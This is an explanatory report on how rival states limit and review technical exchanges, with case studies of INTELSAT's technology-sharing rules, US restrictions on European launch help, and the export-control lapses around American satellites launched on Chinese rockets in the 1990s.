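# Pre-approved scope and national security review in technical exchanges between rival states

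## How rival states set the limits of a technical exchange

A technical exchange is planned contact in which specialists from two states share methods, data or equipment, or do joint work. Rival states have held such exchanges on communications satellites, nuclear weapons and materials, space science and artificial intelligence (AI), even while regarding each other as military threats. Because the subjects are sensitive, officials usually set the scope beforehand, meaning the objectives of the exchange and the topics participants may discuss, and specialists then do the technical work within it.

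Rivals take part because they share some dangers. An accident with one side's weapons could start a war that neither wants. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Terrorists who steal plutonium from a badly guarded store in one country can also threaten the other. Verifying arms agreements also takes specialists, who have to work out measurements that both sides trust. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Cost is another reason to cooperate, and it led the United States and Russia to share a space station.

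Governments also want to know what the other side has. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that a 1994 visit to China's weapons laboratories gave insight "far beyond anything the U.S. had ever been given". When one side learns something this way, the other has disclosed it, so setting limits largely means deciding how much disclosure to tolerate.

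### Officials set the scope, specialists do the work

The usual arrangement has two levels. Officials set the objectives and decide which topics are permitted or excluded, often through an interagency group, a committee of several government departments that approves and supervises the exchange. Below them, scientists and engineers propose activities, carry them out and report back. The clearest example is the programme that American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran from 1994 to 1998. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) described it as unofficial because no government officials joined the exchanges, though their close oversight on each side gave the programme its authority. Direct cooperation that governments authorise and weapons scientists carry out is called a lab-to-lab programme.

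Excluding officials from an exchange lets scientists float ideas without committing their governments. It can also change which permissions a visit needs. Before Hecker's 1994 trip, the physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the early contacts, told him that a visitor who came as a scientist could deal directly with China's nuclear weapons academy, while one who came as an official would have to go through the military commission above it. Yang's advice was "no mixing". Hecker later found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits himself and needed higher approval only when foreign officials took part. The drawback of excluding officials is that specialists cannot bind their governments, so whatever they agree has effect only if officials read it and act.

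Diplomats classify such contacts by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials, track 2 talks are between private experts, and track 1.5 talks include both. In its summary of one US–China nuclear conference, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) credited the unofficial, track 1.5 format with letting participants explore issues in ways that official dialogues normally do not allow. Lab-to-lab work fits this scheme badly because no officials sit in the sessions, yet the participants work for government laboratories. They also need government permission to attend, so a meeting's track number is a poor guide to who set its limits.

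### Two different risks

In a national security review, officials check whether a proposed topic, person or document would give a rival sensitive knowledge. They look for two kinds of harm. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge or equipment that lets others build a dangerous capability. The other is unintended disclosure, which means accidentally revealing how advanced, or how vulnerable, one's own programme is. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same distinction for AI, separating information about how to build more dangerous systems from information about the level a country or developer has reached.

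A topic can risk exposing a state's secrets while posing little risk of proliferation. In 1996 American scientists proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining in China and the United States, which would have helped monitors of the nuclear test ban to interpret their readings. The study posed little proliferation risk, since these signals would not help anyone build a bomb. The Chinese institute that had conducted the country's nuclear tests still declined. According to Prindle, it was concerned that the work might inadvertently reveal information that others could use to determine the yields of past tests.

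The institute's concern was reasonable. The strength of the signal from an underground explosion depends partly on the surrounding rock, and American visitors had already been inside the Chinese test tunnels. What they learned about geology and depth later allowed the United States to estimate Chinese yields more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. One visitor, former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew, toured the site in the early 1980s. He told his hosts he was interested in geology, and they let him take home pieces of drilling core, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse.

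In the opposite case, a country is already well known for making excellent gyroscopes. If its engineers teach a course on machining them, they reveal nothing new about the country's standing, but the visitors may learn to build more accurate missiles. Gyroscopes are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, as does much of what specialists would like to discuss. Export control law addresses part of the problem by requiring a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners, so a lecture may need a licence just as a shipment of equipment does.

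Some harms fall outside both definitions. China built its export control system for dual-use goods in the 1990s, under diplomatic pressure and with technical help from the United States. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that China now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths. The American help was meant to stop dangerous goods from reaching third countries, and a reviewer looking for leaked secrets would have had no reason to object to it.

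Tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly through working together, is harder still to review. In 1981 a Chinese vice premier, Fang Yi, asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up with Western science. In Hecker's account, Rosen advised him to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad each year, for at least a year each, since a week or a month would not be enough to immerse them in the work. If Rosen was right, reviewers should consider the length of a stay as well as its subject. The US Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), the current rule on foreign access to its laboratories, limits both. Approval lasts at most two years for people from countries on the department's sensitive list or for work on sensitive subjects, and up to four years in ordinary cases. Tacit knowledge also complicates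 exchanges that both governments want to succeed, because swapping papers may not be enough to pass on a safety method.

### Six points at which officials can check

Suppose two rival states plan a three-day workshop on locks for a plutonium store. National security reviewers can intervene at six points, from the choice of topic to the report afterwards.

The host's officials first decide which topics the exchange may cover. They approve door locks, motion sensors and key records, but leave out the locks on the weapons themselves. In the American system, every request must identify the information or technology concerned and state whether it is a "sensitive subject". According to Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, sensitive subjects are unclassified, so a topic may need review even if it contains no secrets. They cover anything under export control, research areas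 that the department has marked as restricted, and some protected kinds of information, such as weaknesses in computer systems.

Next, the visiting state names five engineers, and a reviewer notices that one of them has spent his career on missile guidance. The host can refuse him, ask for someone else, or admit him and monitor him. Under the American rule, most foreign researchers must list every job they have held since age 18, while people from the most closely watched countries fill in a separate questionnaire. A worrying background does not always lead to refusal. Three of the five Americans who visited China's nuclear test site in 1990 had ties to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists, and they let all five in.

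The speakers then submit their slides. A reviewer approves a general diagram of a lock and removes a photograph that happens to show the floor plan of a real store. Material that is already public normally doesn't need this review. The Department of Energy exempts requests for information outside the sensitive subjects if the information is already public or there is a documented plan to publish it.

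The host picks a training building with a mock vault as the site and keeps the visitors away from the working store. Even when the people and topics have passed every earlier check, the host can still refuse a site. In February 1994 a delegation from China's weapons programme toured three American weapons laboratories. It also asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit of 1990, but the Department of Energy refused.

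A visitor might ask during a coffee break how long the guards take to reach the vault after an alarm, a question no reviewer saw in advance. The engineer must recognise that the answer would expose a weakness, and decline to give it. Berkeley Lab (2026) requires the host of a foreign visitor to be on site throughout the visit and to know the activities under way, which at least keeps a competent person close enough to hear such questions. Agnew travelled to China as a private citizen, without anyone in that role. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said afterwards that he had told them very little.

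Finally, the engineers write down what each side asked and answered, and officials use the report to decide whether to allow a second workshop and on what subjects. Hecker's report on his October 1994 visit went to the under secretary of energy, with a list of topics the Chinese side had proposed. Officials can also end an arrangement because of a report. If relevant new information about a foreign visitor emerges after access has begun, the responsible American office has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke that access, though it cannot take back what the visitor has already learned.

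Officials have the most control at the start of this sequence. Once the specialists are talking informally over coffee, nearly everything depends on their judgement. This is a reason to brief them well and perhaps also to choose topics where a slip would do little damage.

The American rules are unusually easy to follow because the department publishes them, and they apply to all foreign visitors, not only those from rival states. Limits that two governments negotiate are much harder to study. Bucknall and colleagues contrast the detailed public guidance for universities and companies with the opaque way states manage these risks between themselves. Much of what outsiders know about such limits comes from participants, who tend to think their exchange was worthwhile.

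### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Officials can define the scope of an exchange by listing the permitted topics, so that any other topic needs a new request. Or they can list the forbidden topics and allow everything else.

Suppose someone in the workshop on locks mentions that damp is corroding the bolts, which nobody considered when drafting the scope. With a permitted list, the engineers have to stop and ask before discussing this harmless subject, whereas with a forbidden list they can carry on and perhaps solve the problem that afternoon. Now suppose the conversation turns to a new tamper sensor that one side has also begun fitting to its warheads. A permitted list excludes the sensor even if nobody foresaw it, but a forbidden list excludes it only if officials have heard of it and added it in time.

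A permitted list mostly causes delay, and it also keeps some work from ever starting. Berkeley Lab tells staff to allow 60 days for the review of a visitor from a sensitive country. It offers no way to speed up the review, and it requires a new approval for each visit, even if the same person has passed before. Three visits, each growing out of the one before, would require about six months of review. These figures are for approving people, but a request to add a topic goes through officials in much the same way.

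The American letter that launched the laboratory programme with China suggested starting with arms control and nonproliferation and adding other topics case by case. In Hecker's view, the Americans lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons researchers because this narrow scope kept them from following up the scientific subjects that the two sides had already discussed. Hecker was well placed to see that the contacts lapsed, but he had argued for a broader programme and is not a neutral judge of whether one would have lasted.

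A forbidden list carries risks. It is always somewhat out of date, and Berkeley Lab warns its staff that what counts as sensitive can change over time. Several answers that are harmless separately may also combine to reveal something no official would have approved. If the rival sees a precise list, it can learn where the secrets are. Officials can prevent this by making the wording vaguer, but cautious scientists will then avoid anything that might be covered, losing much of the freedom that is the advantage of a forbidden list.

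In practice, officials mix the two methods. The Department of Energy keeps a list of restricted research areas for visitors from what it calls countries of risk. Requests outside those areas go through the standard review, but a request inside them proceeds only if the head of the responsible field office agrees to pursue it. Staff must then explain in writing how the access would benefit the United States, and an under secretary or a delegate decides. A separate statute bars citizens of some countries from certain facilities, whatever the topic. General rules like these may also miss hazards specific to one technology. In AI, for example, Bucknall and colleagues note that research meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable.

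Exchanges as different as a satellite consortium and a round of AI talks can be compared by asking the same questions about each. Who set the scope, and did both governments have a say? What did they bar, by name or by omission? Who checked that the participants kept to the limits, and when? What went wrong, whether a leak, a lost opportunity or an accusation that nobody could prove? How did the exchange end?

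## INTELSAT: shared ground stations, withheld launch technology

INTELSAT was a consortium of governments and telephone operators that owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites. It started in August 1964 under a temporary agreement, gained a permanent charter in the 1970s and became a private company in 2001. Each member country ran its own ground stations, whose large antennas connected the satellites to local telephone and television networks. The members shared ownership of the satellites and their control equipment in proportion to what each had paid.

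The United States led the effort, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, opened in February 1963 as a privately owned company. In a booklet on its first fifteen years, COMSAT (1978) describes its mandate as setting up a global system with other countries as quickly as practicable. The United States had put its first communications satellite into orbit in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union did so in 1965. Western Europe had no rocket of its own that could launch such satellites, so its governments bargained from a weak position.

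### Comsat's votes

Under the temporary agreement, an interim committee made decisions, and each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives Comsat 61 of the 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each.

Routine matters needed only a simple majority, so Comsat, with 61 votes, could pass them alone once enough members were present. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, satellite types and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total. Comsat therefore needed partners for these decisions, and the 12.2 votes that France and West Germany held together were not quite enough. The other members could not pass them without Comsat because they had only 39 votes between them.

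For most important decisions about the first satellites, the margin dropped to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within sixty days. Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support Comsat could eventually outvote a united Western Europe. New members reduced everyone else's share, but they could hold no more than 17% in total, which would still have left Comsat with 50.6 votes. Comsat also managed the system and placed most of its contracts, though the committee had to approve any above $500,000.

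The Europeans resented this and won better terms in the permanent agreement, which opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) bases votes on the governing board on how much each member uses the satellites, and limits each governor to 40% of the total. A substantive decision needs the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, so even with 40% of the votes, Comsat needed three other governors to block a proposal. The agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote.

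### What members could learn

INTELSAT's members agreed to share nearly all the knowledge they paid for. Contractors normally had to disclose their inventions and technical data to the committee, and every member could use them without paying royalties. The only exception was anything "pertaining to launchers and launchings". Some of the sharing took place in person, because Comsat also had to arrange for technicians nominated by other members to help assess satellite designs.

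Members could use what they learned only for INTELSAT's own system. This rule was hard to enforce because it limited how members used knowledge but did not stop it from spreading. Once French engineers understood a design, only a contract clause prevented them from applying it to a French satellite.

The American government added its own limits. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, informed the State, Defense and Commerce departments, NASA and two communications bodies that Johnson had approved a policy on helping foreign satellite programmes. The policy barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to build their own communications satellite systems. A country that wanted technology had to promise in writing to use it in accordance with INTELSAT's rules.

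Two years later, a slightly looser version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), let agencies withhold satellites, rockets and their components, detailed engineering drawings, production methods, and launches. The restrictions did not cover ground stations, general system concepts or ordinary scientific publications. Agencies judged requests case by case and enforced their decisions through export licences. They could also investigate how a buyer meant to use the technology, and "need not rely on the intention stated by the requestor".

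The stated purpose of withholding launch technology was to protect the single global system from competitors. Another directive, aimed mainly at France, addressed a separate concern about missiles. Both concerns applied to rockets, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can be modified to carry a warhead. The first stage of the rocket that Europe was developing had begun as a British missile, Blue Streak.

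Ground stations raised neither problem to the same degree, and each new one brought INTELSAT more traffic. In the White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966), Johnson directed the government to actively encourage the construction of stations in less developed countries. Grosselin, writing in the *Space Force Journal*, treats this outreach as a tool of strategic competition, in which Washington put ties with newly independent countries ahead of short-term profit. INTELSAT's committee still had to approve every station before it could use the satellites. The members' agreed criteria were technical, such as the station's equipment and location, and included no security test.

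### From lectures to working sessions

Throughout the 1960s and 1970s, trade groups ran seminars on operating and maintaining ground stations. Topics ranged from correcting signal interference to hiring and training staff. Most of the speakers were American or British, and they lectured in such detail that they even specified the bookshelves and reference books a station should have. The station managers in the audience were often frustrated because they wanted to ask about problems at their own sites.

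The seminars became more interactive as the equipment grew more complicated. The INTELSAT V satellites, introduced around 1980, used new frequency bands and dual polarization, which sends two separate signals on the same frequency by orienting their radio waves differently. Every station had to adjust or refit its antenna. A lecture could explain the principle, but an engineer whose antenna was mixing up the two signals needed help with that particular antenna. Much of what operators needed by then was tacit knowledge, so the seminars dealt more with each station's circumstances.

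Officials could not review the operators' questions beforehand, but this mattered little because the American government had already exempted the whole subject of ground stations from its satellite restrictions. A conversation about a misaligned antenna is also unlikely to lead to a discussion of rocket design.

### Soviet and Chinese ground stations

Officials could still object to a sale to a rival despite the exemption. In 1972 the American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling ground station equipment to China because it would improve the Chinese army's internal communications. The concern was plausible, since a station that carries telephone calls between cities can also carry military ones. It applied whether or not Chinese engineers learned to copy the equipment, because China could benefit just by using it.

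INTELSAT's rules would have offered only partial protection against military use. The 1971 agreement barred it for "specialized" services such as navigation and space research, but not for ordinary telephone, telex or leased lines. China joined INTELSAT in August 1977, after the government in Taiwan had withdrawn.

The Soviet Union had its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, but by 1979 INTELSAT ground stations were operating in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania. The Soviet side also received detailed information about the stations and INTELSAT's technical standards. American officials thought INTELSAT was too far ahead for Intersputnik to compete worldwide, and preferred to draw the Soviet Union into the system. Sharing was a way to keep INTELSAT's lead, because a country that had paid for an INTELSAT antenna had less reason to build a rival network.

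INTELSAT is fairly weak evidence about whether rivals can work together on sensitive technology. The nineteen countries that the 1964 agreement listed as prospective members were the United States, its allies and a few neutral countries, and Soviet engineers came in mainly as users of a finished system. Officials set the scope through a treaty, export licences and control over the supply of rockets, and did not need to approve the seminars topic by topic, as American and Chinese officials later did for their nuclear laboratories. The technology was also unusually easy to separate, with the antenna in one country and the launch pad in another. The separation was less complete when Chinese rockets carried American satellites in the 1990s, and launch know-how reached China.

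### Launch help with conditions

The United States was willing to give Europe some help with rockets. *U.S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) set out a substantial offer to the body building Europe's rocket. It included management training at NASA, use of NASA's test facilities, advice on separating rocket stages and reaching high orbits, and, subject to export control, technology from the American Atlas rocket. In return, European governments had to agree not to use any of it for nuclear missiles, not to pass it to other countries without permission, and not to build communications satellites outside INTELSAT or the American military system.

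Part of the reasoning was that civilian rockets would compete with missiles for engineers and money. France was a particular target. Its missiles burned solid fuel, so American officials saw an advantage in encouraging French work on liquid-hydrogen upper stages. NASA was less forthcoming than the offer suggested and avoided giving the technical comments that ELDO requested on those stages.

The hardest dispute was over Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build together. When the project's directors asked about a launch, NASA replied in October 1968 that it would provide one for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any operational system that might follow, and chose Europa II, an unfinished European rocket.

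American suspicions had some basis. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), French and German officials presented the project as purely experimental in order to qualify for American help, but within months they admitted unofficially that they saw it as the first phase of an operational system.

Launches then became part of a larger bargain. NASA wanted Europe to help pay for the space shuttle, and Secretary of State Rogers reported that the Europeans would give up their own rocket only if the United States promised to launch their regional communications satellites (Rogers, 1971, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). In October 1970 the State Department had offered to launch any such satellite unless INTELSAT found against it. After Comsat's president complained, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson told him that the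 government would now promise a launch only if two-thirds of INTELSAT's assembly approved the satellite. Johnson added that there was "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected (Johnson, 1971, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*).

Under the 1971 agreement, the assembly's findings on separate satellite systems were only recommendations. Washington made launches depend on them, which gave them a force that the other members had refused to write into the treaty.

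The United States softened its terms a little afterwards. It dropped the link to the shuttle in September 1971, and the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) offered all countries paid launches for peaceful projects consistent with international agreements. Europa II had failed in November 1971, and Europe cancelled it in April 1973. Symphonie's directors asked both superpowers for a launch. The Soviet space agency was willing but could not manage it before 1976, so the directors turned to NASA.

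The three governments exchanged notes on 21 and 24 June 1974, published in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series as *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*. The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. *The unfinished Symphonie*, an online history by Inventing Europe, describes the contract as allowing only experimental and humanitarian uses. France and West Germany confirmed that the project was experimental, but the terms left limited room for operational use, in which case the two countries agreed to follow INTELSAT's decisions.

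### Whether the restrictions slowed Europe

The American restrictions probably delayed Symphonie somewhat and reduced its capability. Choosing Europa II limited each satellite to about 400 pounds, and the designers had to cut the transmitting antennas from three to two. In spring 1970 the project also failed to obtain several important components from American manufacturers. CIA analysts had little doubt that the Europeans could develop the parts themselves, but expected further delays.

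Much of the trouble originated in Europe, though. The two governments insisted on dividing the contracts equally, which repeatedly forced them to reshuffle the work, and the budget rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970. The eventual switch to an American rocket delayed the project by only about six months. An unconditional American promise in 1968 might have put Symphonie in orbit sooner, but it would not have solved the project's management problems.

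The restrictions also pushed Europe towards a rocket of its own, though their effect is easy to overstate. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by ArianeGroup, the rocket's present manufacturer, traces the Ariane programme to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". The agreement of June 1974 can't have been the cause, because European ministers had already given general approval on 20 December 1972, according to the preamble to the Ariane arrangement in Tractatenblad's *Arrangement between certain European Governments and the European Space Research Organisation* (1974). NASA's reply of 1968 and the State Department's reversal of 1971 came early enough to matter.

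European governments had been negotiating over a joint rocket since 1960, five years before the American policy on foreign satellites. France wanted independence in this field as it did in nuclear weapons, and several governments wanted to keep the expertise they had already paid for. Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, is more measured than the manufacturer and says in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* that Symphonie "helped" lead to the decision to create Ariane.

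The narrower American aims had mixed results. Symphonie never became a commercial competitor to INTELSAT. But France tested its first ballistic missiles in 1967 anyway, and Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launches. By the mid-1980s INTELSAT was launching some of its satellites from Kourou, the European launch site in French Guiana.

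## American satellites on Chinese rockets, 1988–1999

The United States had kept rocket technology out of what INTELSAT's members shared. From 1988 it let American companies launch their satellites on Chinese rockets, so engineers from the two countries had to work together at a Chinese launch site.

American satellites flew on Chinese rockets mainly because American rockets were in short supply. In the 1980s the US government planned to launch nearly all satellites on the space shuttle, and manufacturers began to wind down production of the older Atlas and Titan rockets. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the government allowed commercial satellites on the shuttle only in exceptional cases. China began selling launches on its Long March rockets soon afterwards. Price also mattered. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist on Soviet and Chinese missiles, wrote the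 rocket chapter of Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues' *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University assessment. He says an American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one.

To launch American satellites, China had to sign three treaties on the use of space, promise not to undercut Western launch prices, and accept an agreement protecting American technology while the satellites were in China (Smith, McLoughlin and Boesman, *Technology Transfer to China*, 1999). Allowing the launches helped American satellite makers but threatened the companies that were starting to sell launches. By the end of May 1999 Chinese rockets had made 20 commercial launches of American-built satellites. Sixteen succeeded, one left its satellite in the wrong orbit and three failed completely.

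### What the engineers could discuss

The two governments signed the technology agreement in December 1988 and a revised version in February 1993. China promised not to seek unauthorized information, and American staff were to control the satellite and its equipment day and night. This was demanding because the Xichang launch site was inside a Chinese military base.

Each launch also needed an export licence, at first always from the State Department, which controls arms exports. Under a 1991 licence, Hughes, which built the first three satellites, needed separate approval to give any help that might let China "design, develop, or enhance the performance of" its rockets or missiles. The House Select Committee that later investigated the launches, chaired by Christopher Cox, quotes this licence in its report.

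The manufacturer then had to write a technology transfer control plan describing how its staff would keep to the licence. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the Pentagon office that approves these plans, still requires them for some exports. In its *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021), DTSA asks companies to protect any information that could improve another country's spacecraft, missiles or launchers.

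DTSA also supplied monitors, many of them Air Force officers on temporary assignment. A monitor was supposed to attend every technical meeting with the Chinese, starting as early as two years before a launch, and to keep a daily log at the launch site.

In these meetings the engineers were allowed to exchange "form, fit and function" data, meaning what they needed to attach the satellite to the rocket. This included the satellite's dimensions, its mechanical and electrical connections, and the conditions it would have to survive in flight. They were not allowed to discuss how to improve the rocket.

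The technical exchanges needed for a launch were sometimes hard to separate from help with rocket design. Before a launch, engineers run a coupled loads analysis, which calculates how the rocket and the satellite will shake together. The satellite's builder needs the result to know whether the satellite will survive. But if the Chinese part of the calculation is wrong, correcting it may also show the Chinese how to design a better rocket.

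American law also required a licence for helping a foreigner to design or repair a rocket, which counted as a "defense service" even if every fact involved was public. An experienced rocket designer might need a licence to use an encyclopaedia article to steer a technical discussion with a Chinese engineer, although anyone could give the engineer the same article. The rule therefore covered some tacit knowledge, since an expert's main contribution is often knowing which public fact matters.

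Monitoring was weaker in practice than on paper. Monitors trained for three days, and one launch campaign used as many as five in succession. The security guards worked for the manufacturer, whose managers wanted to launch on time. One programme manager repeatedly told a monitor that security was ninth on his list of priorities. DTSA could stop a launch, but it had no smaller penalty for lapses such as an unlocked cabinet or an unescorted visitor. Congressional investigators found many such lapses, but no witness who could confirm that controlled technology had leaked as a result.

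### Two failed nose cones

On 21 December 1992 a Long March 2E rocket exploded 48 seconds after lift-off, destroying the Hughes satellite Optus B2. Hughes engineers came to believe that the fairing, the nose cone that encloses the satellite, had collapsed and crushed it. The fairing was part of the rocket, so they could not explain the problem to the Chinese without discussing the rocket's design.

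Hughes informally asked the State Department about its chances of getting a licence. In April 1993 the company's Washington office reported that a licence was likely if Hughes could prove that the information would only make satellites safer. It said officials would almost certainly refuse if there was even a slight possibility that the information could help Chinese missiles. Hughes managers concluded that they probably couldn't get a licence.

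The Chinese side would not accept blame either. In May 1993 Hughes and China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, signed a statement in which each accepted that the other had found no flaw in its own equipment. Hughes's representative in Beijing later summed up the statement as "the conclusion is no conclusion".

Hughes nevertheless suggested changes to the fairing, including stronger rivets. A June 1993 fax approving the transfer bears the signature of Al Coates, a DTSA monitor. Coates later doubted that he had approved it. He lacked the authority in any case, because a monitor could enforce a State Department licence but not expand what it allowed.

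China added rivets but, according to Franklin, did not make the structural changes Hughes had suggested. The replacement satellite reached orbit in August 1994. In January 1995 another Long March 2E failed in the same way, destroying the Hughes satellite Apstar 2. A frank exchange about the fairing in 1993 might have prevented this, but China's refusal to admit a fault was as much an obstacle as American licensing.

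By then the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of some satellites, and its licence for Apstar 2 did not require a monitor. Hughes investigated the failure from February to August 1995 with nobody from the Pentagon present. A Commerce official told Congress that Hughes had done its analysis without the Chinese launch company. But according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *China* (2003), Pentagon reviewers, who received the documents only in July 1998, found that Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers and had shown them serious flaws in how they modelled the forces on the fairing.

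The Commerce Department reviewed Hughes's findings before they went to China, but the State Department still controlled anything that would improve a rocket. The Select Committee concluded that Hughes officials knew this when they went to Commerce. The Commerce licensing officer approved the release without consulting the State Department or the Pentagon. He had assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, and later acknowledged his mistake.

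### The Intelsat 708 review

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over before it cleared the launch tower. It flew for 22 seconds, hit a hillside and destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite that the American company Loral had built for INTELSAT.

The crash also scattered American equipment across Chinese territory. Chinese officials kept the Loral and INTELSAT staff away from the wreckage for about twelve hours. The only American monitor reported that the searchers had recovered the satellite's encryption equipment, but Loral's engineers could not find it in the debris that reached California.

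Chinese investigators soon blamed the inertial measurement unit, which tells a rocket which way it is pointing. They thought a wire had broken in the unit's inner frame. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures, so on 14 March they said they would insure the next Hughes satellite, Apstar 1A, only if China produced a final report on the crash and independent experts reviewed it. This condition practically guaranteed that Western engineers would discuss the guidance system of a Chinese rocket.

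Around 10 April, China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. Loral's president, Robert Berry, agreed by telephone, and later said he had been worried about safety at the launch site. Loral had no licence for this work. Its licences for Intelsat 708 covered the launch but not an investigation, and its newer licences for two other satellites expressly excluded any discussion of rocket failures. A week earlier, Loral had offered to attend failure reviews for those two launches without commenting or asking questions.

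Loral had a security committee, set up with the Pentagon when foreign investors bought 49% of the company. Berry told it about the review on 11 April. Stephen Bryen, an outside member, recommended sending any report to the State Department before China saw it. The others agreed, but the committee didn't assign anyone to arrange this, and nobody told Lim.

The reviewers first met at Loral's offices in California on 22 April. They included staff from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz, and retired experts from other firms and INTELSAT. A Loral export official gave them a short briefing, although he had never prepared one for a failure review. He said that they had no licence but could ask questions, accept or reject China's conclusions, and discuss public information. His advice overlooked the rule on defense services. He later said that there had been too little time to get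 a licence.

Four Chinese engineers joined the discussions in California, and 22 attended a second round in Beijing on 30 April and 1 May. No American monitor attended either round, though a licence would almost certainly have required one. On 23 April Nick Yen, the Loral engineer who served as the review's secretary, described it to officials at the office of the US Trade Representative. Nobody there handled export licences, and Yen did not mention that Loral lacked one.

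Much of the discussion concerned gaps in the Chinese explanation. The broken-wire theory accounted for only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. It also did not explain why readings from the follow-up frame, another part of the guidance unit, had stayed flat while the rocket veered. The Chinese regarded those readings as bad data. The reviewers suspected that the readings might be a clue, and recommended tests to see whether the circuit had broken somewhere else.

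On 7 May, on Lim's instructions, Yen faxed a draft report to the reviewers and to China Great Wall. No American official had reviewed it. Two days later Loral's general counsel found a copy on her desk and sent it to outside lawyers because she could not judge the technical content. On 10 May she and the export control manager decided to hold the report back. The manager went to Yen's office, saw copies waiting to go out, and told Yen they needed State Department approval. He did not ask whether any had already been sent. Yen faxed the final version to China the same day.

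The Pentagon learned of the report when Robert Kovac, an analyst at DTSA, read about it in the trade paper *Space News*. He called Loral on about 14 May. The government ordered Loral and Hughes to stop, and a third round of meetings planned for June never took place.

### Whether Chinese missiles improved

China started testing the follow-up frame around 20 May, ten days after it received the final report, and finished by late June. In September it announced that the fault was bad electrical joints inside an amplifier in the frame.

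American agencies disagreed about how much the review had helped China. In June 1996 the CIA, which considered only ballistic missiles, found no proliferation concern. Two months later the Pentagon concluded that the reviewers had very likely led China to the real fault, and saw potential for moderate harm to national security. In 1997 DTSA predicted that both China's rockets and its missiles would become more reliable. In 1998 an interagency team judged more cautiously that the review may have helped China find the fault sooner. The team worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure.

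According to a CIA comparison reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, satellite rockets and long-range missiles use the same equipment in six of eleven categories and similar equipment in four. Guidance is one of the similar categories, so knowledge of rocket guidance does not automatically transfer to missiles. One Chinese engineer who attended both rounds of the 1996 review was deputy head of an institute for control devices and could have briefed colleagues who designed missile guidance.

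The Select Committee alleged harm, but it reported that American agencies agreed that any improvement would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes a committee member, John Spratt, making the same point and adding that Chinese missiles had not gained payload capacity either.

Franklin doubts that the missiles gained much. The wide fairings that failed in 1992 and 1995 were of little use on missiles, and the committee itself noted that China's deployed missiles had no fairings. Franklin also thinks the Long March guidance unit was poorly suited to the mobile missile China was developing, which would accelerate harder and have to withstand transport by road. The interagency team likewise considered the unit an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles.

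Franklin argues that the Chinese had suspected the follow-up frame early in their search for the 1996 fault and might have returned to it without help. They had listed it as a possibility in March but ruled it out by mid-April, and the analysis they presented to the reviewers in Beijing left only the inner frame. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had changed their minds independently ten days after receiving the report. Franklin tends to agree with the interagency team that the report may have sped up the discovery.

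He also describes the review as straightforward engineering, much like what junior Chinese engineers were probably doing already. Yet he says it taught the Chinese one important lesson, that American managers would not accept an explanation that differed even slightly from the flight data. This is close to the interagency team's main worry. A reviewer could have removed a diagram from the report much more easily than a demonstration of how to think about a failure.

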